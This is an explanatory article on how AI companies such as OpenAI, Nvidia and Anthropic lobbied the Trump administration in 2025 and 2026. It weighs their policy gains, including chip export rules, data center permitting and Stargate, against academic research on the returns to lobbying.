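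Public Citizen counts OpenAI's Pentagon contract among the company's gains from its relationship with Trump. But a month after awarding that contract, the Pentagon gave OpenAI's competitors Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic had donated far less to the inauguration but was doing as well as OpenAI at that point. The government began treating the two companies differently in 2026, when Anthropic refused some military uses of its models.

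Just Security, a law and policy journal, compared submissions to the White House and found that many shared themes, including infrastructure, federal override of state laws, and more use of AI. That makes it difficult to credit OpenAI alone for anything in the plan. The industry as a whole may still have influenced it, since officials heard the same requests from many companies. But Trump's January 2025 order had already made it policy to remove barriers to AI, and Lehane quoted that order at the top of OpenAI's submission.

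### OpenAI lost to Nvidia on chips

OpenAI's request on exports conflicted with Nvidia's. OpenAI wanted China to remain under "strict export controls" and suggested extending them to chips needed for large-scale inference (running trained models). Nvidia's H20 is well suited to that task, but Trump eventually allowed sales of both the H20 and the much more powerful H200.

OpenAI also wanted to revise the diffusion rule, while Nvidia wanted to get rid of it. The administration abandoned the rule. This removed the limits on how much computing power many countries could buy, as OpenAI had asked, but also ended the three-part system OpenAI wanted to keep.

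Nvidia spent more on lobbying than OpenAI in 2025, so these results are consistent with the idea that the bigger spender wins. But AI companies wanted incompatible things, so it is inaccurate to say that the government gave "the AI industry" what it wanted.

### Faster permits for data centers

On July 23, 2025, the same day as the plan, Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). It covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, as well as projects to build the equipment and energy supplies they depend on.

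The National Environmental Policy Act usually requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. The order directs agencies to create more "categorical exclusions", which let certain kinds of projects skip the detailed study. Under the order, federal financing is also presumed not to trigger a review if it covers less than half of a project's cost. The order also directs agencies to offer federal land for data centers.

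Trump's July order included categorical exclusions, which OpenAI had requested in March. But OpenAI had already published proposals for faster infrastructure permits in November 2024, and in December, before taking office, Trump promised quick approvals to anyone who invested $1 billion or more in the United States. On January 14, 2025, President Biden issued an order on AI infrastructure that included plans for data centers on federal land. Trump's July order revoked it. Since both administrations wanted to build data centers quickly, OpenAI's lobbying in 2025 probably wasn't the deciding factor.

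Any company with a large enough project can use the order, including one that has never hired a lobbyist. The order's size requirement favors big companies over small ones, but not OpenAI over Google, Meta or xAI.

The order is also less useful than it sounds, because a data center on private land may need no major federal approval. Its biggest problems may be local permits and access to the power grid. Three months after Trump signed the order, Lehane (2025) wrote to the White House that a "regulatory chokehold" was still preventing the country from building enough power, and asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year.

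As public anger over electricity prices grew in 2026, the government wanted something in return. Executives from OpenAI, Meta and five other companies joined Trump to sign a pledge to supply the power for their own data centers. Public Citizen says the pledge is voluntary and unenforceable.

### Stargate is a private investment

Stargate is often presented as OpenAI's biggest success with the administration. Trump announced the $500 billion data center project at the White House on January 21, 2025, alongside Sam Altman, Oracle's Larry Ellison and SoftBank's Masayoshi Son.

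The $500 billion was to come from the companies and their investors. Trump's announcement contained no federal grant or loan, and construction at the first site, in Abilene, Texas, had begun in 2024. OpenAI got publicity and a president with a personal interest in the project's success. That might make officials more helpful, but it would be wrong to count the $500 billion as a return on lobbying.

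Trump also benefited, because he could claim credit for a huge investment on his second day in office. Altman told him, "we wouldn't be able to do this without you, Mr. President."

By late October 2025, OpenAI had announced six sites with nearly 7 gigawatts of capacity and said it would reach its full commitment of 10 gigawatts by the end of the year. Both figures are for planned capacity, not finished data centers. Public Citizen reported in 2026 that disagreements and delays had held the project back.

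### The dispute over federal backing

OpenAI did ask for public money in its October letter. It wanted Congress to extend a federal tax credit, which covers 35 percent of the cost of building chip factories, to AI data centers, servers and electrical equipment. On $100 billion of eligible spending, the credit would be worth $35 billion, nearly 12,000 times what OpenAI spent on lobbying in 2025. OpenAI also requested grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of parts and materials.

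Few people noticed the letter until November 5, when OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that the government could "backstop" the financing of AI infrastructure. With a loan guarantee, taxpayers repay the lender if the borrower can't, so the borrower pays less interest. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking a bailout in advance. Later that day, Friar said the company was not asking for a backstop and that her choice of word had confused the point.

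David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, responded the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI" and that if one leading company failed, others would take its place. Altman said OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that it had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories.

Altman's statement is consistent with the October letter, which requested guarantees for manufacturers and a tax credit for data centers. It is harder to reconcile with the March submission, in which OpenAI supported "government offtake and guarantees" and federal loans to get more capital into AI infrastructure. (Offtake is a promise to buy what a project produces, in this case computing power.) OpenAI described these measures as ideas the administration had already proposed.

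Sacks ruled out rescuing a failing company, but his answer left room for other federal help, such as subsidizing a new building. In July, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to start a program of financial support for qualifying projects, which could include loans, guarantees, grants and purchase agreements. Data centers are eligible, but the program depends on money from Congress.

A company could get federal money without increasing its lobbying. In August 2025, the government agreed to invest $8.9 billion in Intel, which cut its lobbying budget substantially that year. Most of that money came from grants the Biden administration had already awarded Intel, and the Trump administration took a stake of about 10% in the company in exchange.

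## What research says about lobbying's effects, applied to this case

Intel received federal money in a year when it cut its lobbying, and Anthropic faced new export controls in a quarter when it lobbied more than ever. Because critics and defenders of the industry can each find a company that fits their argument, political scientists and economists study many decisions at once, including ones that never made the news. They have found that the bigger spender often loses, but that lobbying can still be an excellent investment.

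### Why the effect is hard to measure

A higher success rate among companies with large lobbying budgets wouldn't prove that lobbying works, because companies choose when to lobby. They spend more when a decision is worth more to them and when they think they can win, so the policies they support might have passed anyway. Lobbying can also look useless when it helped, for example if a company in trouble hires lobbyists and loses but would have fared worse without them.

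Opponents lobby too. If two sides each spend $5 million and their efforts cancel out, their spending doesn't predict the result, even though either side might have lost if it had spent nothing. Officials may also agree with a company before it contacts them, as the White House says Trump did.

Economists sometimes get around these problems by finding an outside event that changes how much companies lobby but has no other effect on the policy. Such events are very hard to find, as Kang (2015) noted in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*. The disclosure forms also make the work harder, because a company reports one total with no breakdown by policy.

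### Following 98 issues for four years

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues wanted a sample of everything lobbyists work on, including little-known issues. They drew organizations from federal lobbying reports, giving the most active ones the highest chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue they had worked on. The resulting 98 issues ranged from trade with China to Medicaid payments for social workers. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002. They sorted the participants into 214 "sides", each with a shared goal, and checked after two and four years which sides had succeeded.

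Policy stayed the same on most of the issues, with 68 unchanged after two years and 58 after four. The table shows how often the side with more of a given resource got what it wanted.

| Resource | How often the side with more of it won | Issues compared |
|---|---|---|
| Allies among committee leaders and department officials | 56% | 55 |
| Former officials working as lobbyists | 55% | 40 |
| Lobbying spending | 52% | 64 |
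| Campaign contributions | 47% | 64 |
| Allies in the White House or congressional leadership | 45% | 31 |

None of these results was statistically significant. One reason is that a rich group on one side tends to bring out rich groups on the other. Another is that rich and poor groups often lobby on the same side and get the same outcome, so the wealth of any one group predicts little. Drug companies and AIDS activists, for example, jointly lobbied for money to buy AIDS drugs for people without adequate insurance.

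Baumgartner and his coauthors found that money helped somewhat when they compared each side's overall resources with its opponents' and allowed for other factors. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile in relative resources raised the estimated chance of success after two years from 76 to 94 percent for defenders of an existing policy, and from 17 to 32 percent for sides that wanted change. Both effects were weaker after four years. One side had a large resource advantage on only 19 of the 98 issues.

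The administration's position mattered more. When it pushed for change, the chance that an existing policy would survive two years fell from 88 to 29 percent. When it defended the policy, the chance of change fell from 24 to 6 percent. (The 45 percent in the table doesn't contradict this, because it also counts congressional leaders, and both sides often had powerful allies.)

The main decisions of 2025 fit these patterns. Nvidia, with the White House on its side, successfully defended existing law against the GAIN AI Act. Supporters of the state-law moratorium needed Congress to change the law and failed to get that change. The limits on chip sales to China changed when the White House changed its position. But Baumgartner and his coauthors took the administration's position as given, whereas the dispute over Nvidia is about how Trump came to hold his. Their findings therefore can't show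 whether the purchase, agenda or dealmaking explanation is right. They also warn that their method may undercount issues that agencies handle without Congress, such as chip licenses.

The results also don't rule out an advantage for wealthy interests. Existing policy already reflects earlier rounds of lobbying, so a group that won years ago may only need to prevent change. AI companies began 2025 with few federal rules written specifically for AI, so they could often get much of what they wanted from Congress if it passed nothing.

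Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) gives a reason to think a few companies could be powerful even if total spending predicts little. It cites the political scientist Martin Gilens, who found that the positions of the most established interest groups influence which policies the government adopts. Meta, Amazon and Google might belong in that group. But Baumgartner and colleagues found no relationship between a side's success and how many of Fortune magazine's 25 most powerful lobbying organizations supported it. On 17 issues, those organizations opposed one another, as Nvidia and Microsoft did over the GAIN AI Act. Congress also rejected the moratorium even though Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta reportedly all wanted it.

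### A 22,000 percent return

The best-known estimate of the return on lobbying comes from *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009). A 2004 law temporarily let American multinationals bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of no more than 5.25 percent, instead of the usual 35 percent. The researchers used audited tax disclosures to compare companies' tax savings with their lobbying spending. The 93 companies that lobbied for the tax break spent $282.7 million and saved $62.5 billion, or more than $220 for every dollar spent. The drugmaker Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million lobbying for the provision and gained more than $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?* (2009).

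This calculation credits lobbying with the entire saving, which assumes the tax break had no chance without it. It also leaves out whatever companies spent on tax proposals that failed. Companies that hadn't lobbied used the break too, bringing home about $90 billion of the $298 billion in the study. At the same rate of saving, that would have cut their taxes by roughly $27 billion. Mazza told The Christian Science Monitor that nobody knew whether the return was typical, because the direct benefit of lobbying is usually impossible to estimate.

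### How a small effect can be worth paying for

Kang identified 538 energy policies in bills from 2007 and 2008, including policies that failed. She tracked each one from bill to bill, since a proposal that fails in one bill often reappears in another. Congress enacted 45 of the 538. She grouped the main energy companies and trade associations into four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) and built a model in which each coalition decides how much to spend on lobbying while expecting the others to respond.

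Lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by an average of only 0.05 percentage points. Where both sides lobbied, they canceled out about 20 percent of each other's effect. But even with no opponents, a coalition that spent $3 million could have shifted a policy's chances by no more than about 1.2 points. The average return was still 137 to 152 percent, a net gain of around $1.40 to $1.50 per dollar spent.

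Both results can be true because the expected gain from lobbying is the change in a policy's chances multiplied by what the policy is worth:

*Return = (change in probability × value of the policy − spending) ÷ spending*

The coal coalition spent about $292,000 on each policy it lobbied on, and the average policy was worth about $802 million to it. Lobbying would therefore pay for itself if it raised the coalition's chance of getting the outcome it wanted by 0.04 percentage points.

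The formula also shows why Kang's returns are so much lower than the tax study's. If lobbying raised the tax break's chances by one percentage point, the expected gain was $625 million and the return was 121 percent, close to Kang's estimates. The tax study's 22,000 percent is correct only if lobbying raised the chances from zero to 100 percent. Nobody knows how much lobbying raised them, but the companies would have profited from any increase above half a percentage point.

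The positive returns to lobbying that Kang estimated are partly built into her model. Lobbying reports don't show what a coalition spent on each policy, so she assumed that coalitions spend until another dollar would no longer pay for itself. Coalitions that behave this way don't expect to lose money on lobbying. She checked her estimates of what policies were worth against 27 policies that authorized specific amounts of federal spending, mostly for renewable energy. Those amounts averaged $736 million, compared with her model's average of $770 million for policies that directly concerned renewables.

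In her main model, lobbying was much more effective against a policy than for one. With $3 million, a coalition could lower a policy's chances by 1.2 points but raise them by only 0.05. The difference disappears in an alternative version of the model, so it is less certain than her other results. But Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* similarly reports that lobbying on a major 2009 climate bill was significantly more effective when it came from companies that expected to lose money from the bill.

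The model covers only proposals already in a bill, so it can't measure lobbying that keeps an idea out of Congress. Kang's *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment* also leaves the effect on what bills contain to future research. These gaps matter for AI because a company may benefit most when a rule is never proposed.

### Connections and help for allies

*Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) isolates the value of connections by using a sudden change that lobbyists don't control, the departure of a US senator they once worked for. When the senator left office, the revenue these lobbyists generated fell by 24 percent. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger for more senior senators. The lobbyists' skills didn't change when the senator left, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection.

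The growth of Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm close to Trump, looks like the same effect in reverse. The comparison is less clear-cut because new tariffs also sent many companies looking for lobbyists. A lobbyist's revenue measures what clients will pay for access, which may be more than the access is worth.

Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argue that lobbying can work by helping legislators who already share the lobbyists' goals, without changing anybody's mind. Legislators have too little time and staff to pursue everything they care about. Lobbyists give their allies policy information, political intelligence and labor, which makes it easier for them to work on the lobbyists' issue than on something else.

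One lobbyist interviewed by Baumgartner and colleagues, for example, said their group started a campaign with a count of the House (131 members firmly in favor, 223 firmly against and 81 mixed) and gave it to the party officials gathering votes. About 40 percent of the advocates in the study were government officials who were themselves pushing for an outcome.

If Hall and Deardorff are right, lobbying can matter even when the agenda explanation is correct. Trump could have wanted to override state AI laws from the beginning, and companies could still have helped his staff by finding laws to attack and supplying arguments against them. The theory would also explain why companies lobby officials who already agree with them. It fits Nvidia's case less well, because the company needed the administration to reverse a restriction that the administration had just imposed. Even so, Nvidia had an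 ally in the White House, David Sacks, who could use its arguments with his colleagues.

### Studies of AI policy

Research on AI companies' influence is newer and focuses mostly on how they try to shape policy. Much of it concerns "regulatory capture". *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. The researchers conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society groups, but approached no one who worked at a company developing general-purpose AI.

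Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials consider and how they think about them, came up as a channel of influence in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, and influence over academic research in 10. Most of the experts worried that capture would produce weak rules or none, but most also thought it hadn't yet happened in the United States.

That judgment describes an earlier period, since the interviews took place a year before Trump returned to office. The emphasis on agenda-setting is still useful because neither lobbying totals nor Kang's model can measure that kind of influence. The interviews also show why people disagree about whether capture has occurred. The experts named 14 goals for AI regulation, so an outcome that one considers capture may look like good policy to another.

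Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, take a much more critical view and call capture an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms that can enable it and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape, and that the national interest requires a lighter approach. All three resemble arguments that AI companies and the Trump administration made in 2025.

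The count doesn't show how much influence the companies had, and the researchers say they did not try to measure the extent of capture or identify its causes. News articles overrepresent conflict and scandal. The paper also overstates Trump's December 2025 order by calling it a ban on state AI regulation.

A third study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), tested whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical information by analyzing 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Companies cited less evidence than most other commenters. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as companies. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the companies' rate.

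This is evidence against one theory of how companies gain influence, but it is little help in judging how much influence they have. Many of the proposals had not led to regulations, so Tran and colleagues couldn't test whether the comments changed anything. A company whose chief executive can call the president also has less need to cite sources in its comments. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule that matches a group's preferences doesn't by itself prove capture. That warning applies equally to the lists of favors that critics have compiled since January 2026.

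### What Nvidia's lobbying had to achieve

Nvidia reported $4.95 million in lobbying for 2025. That lobbying would have paid for itself if it raised Nvidia's chance of earning the profit at stake in China by at least $4.95 million divided by that profit. The table below assumes that half of Nvidia's revenue from these sales would be profit before the government took its share, and that Nvidia would bear the full cost of that share (15 percent for the H20 and 25 percent for the H200). It also treats all of Nvidia's lobbying as being about China, which overstates the required increase.

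| Sales at stake | Profit after the government's share | Improvement in the odds needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $8 billion, the H20 sales Nvidia expected to lose in one quarter of 2025 | $2.8 billion | 0.18 percentage points |
| $32 billion, four such quarters | $11.2 billion | 0.04 percentage points |
| $2.4 billion, licensed sales in the quarter that ended in October 2026 | $0.6 billion | 0.8 percentage points |

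In the first case, the lobbying would have paid for itself if it raised the chance of getting permission from 50 percent to 50.18 percent. If Nvidia really spent ten times what it reported on influence, the chance would still have needed to rise by less than 2 percentage points. Even the disappointing sales of late 2026 would have justified the expense if lobbying had raised the chance by one percentage point.

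The break-even calculation explains why Nvidia would lobby, but it isn't evidence that the lobbying worked. It shows how much the odds had to change for Nvidia to break even, while the dispute is over how much lobbying changed them. The break-even figures would be the same if Trump had kept the restrictions, or if trade talks with China had already settled the matter. A company can also have good reason to lobby and get nothing for it, as Nvidia did in early 2025, just before the government restricted the H20.

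An effect this small would also be impossible to detect. By standard statistical methods, a researcher would need more than a million comparable decisions with lobbying, and as many without it, to reliably tell a 50 percent chance from a 50.18 percent chance, but Trump eased the chip limits only twice.

Dividing the $2.4 billion in sales by the $4.95 million Nvidia spent on lobbying gives $485 per dollar, but this is a poor measure of the return on lobbying. It has the same weakness as the 22,000 percent figure because it attributes every sale to lobbying. It also counts sales, when only the profit benefits Nvidia.

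### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI sell similar products, and each spent about $3 million on lobbying in 2025. If spending determined results, they should have done about equally well.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about state laws, and each succeeded where it had strong allies. Anthropic opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, as did many state officials from both parties, and the Senate removed it. OpenAI wanted federal protection from state rules, as did Trump, who signed the December order. Both companies wanted strict controls on chip exports to China, and Anthropic campaigned for them publicly, but Trump eased the controls. These results fit the findings of Baumgartner and his coauthors. The side defending existing law won in Congress, and the executive branch followed the White House's position.

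The companies also differed in other ways that might have affected how the administration treated them in 2026, when only Anthropic faced export controls on its models. OpenAI's leaders gave far more to Trump's causes, while Anthropic refused some military uses of its models and funded groups that want stronger AI rules. The comparison therefore shows only that similar lobbying budgets didn't bring similar treatment.

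### ByteDance and TikTok

ByteDance cut its lobbying by about 20 percent in 2025, yet it benefited from federal policy that year. A law passed by Congress in 2024 required it to sell TikTok's American business by January 2025 or see the app banned. Trump repeatedly postponed the deadline, which let TikTok keep operating in one of its most valuable markets. This doesn't fit the idea that favors went to companies that increased their lobbying.

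But ByteDance still spent far more than Nvidia, so its experience doesn't show that a company doesn't need to lobby. Trump's support may even have caused the cut. In 2024, ByteDance was trying to persuade hundreds of members of Congress. A year later, its immediate future depended on a president who had promised during his campaign to save the app, so it had far fewer people to persuade.

The ByteDance investor Jeffrey Yass and his wife have spent heavily on politics, and some of that money, which lobbying reports don't include, could also have reached Trump's party. ByteDance is therefore a poor example of rising lobbying budgets buying favors in 2025, but it doesn't rule out that political money more broadly did.
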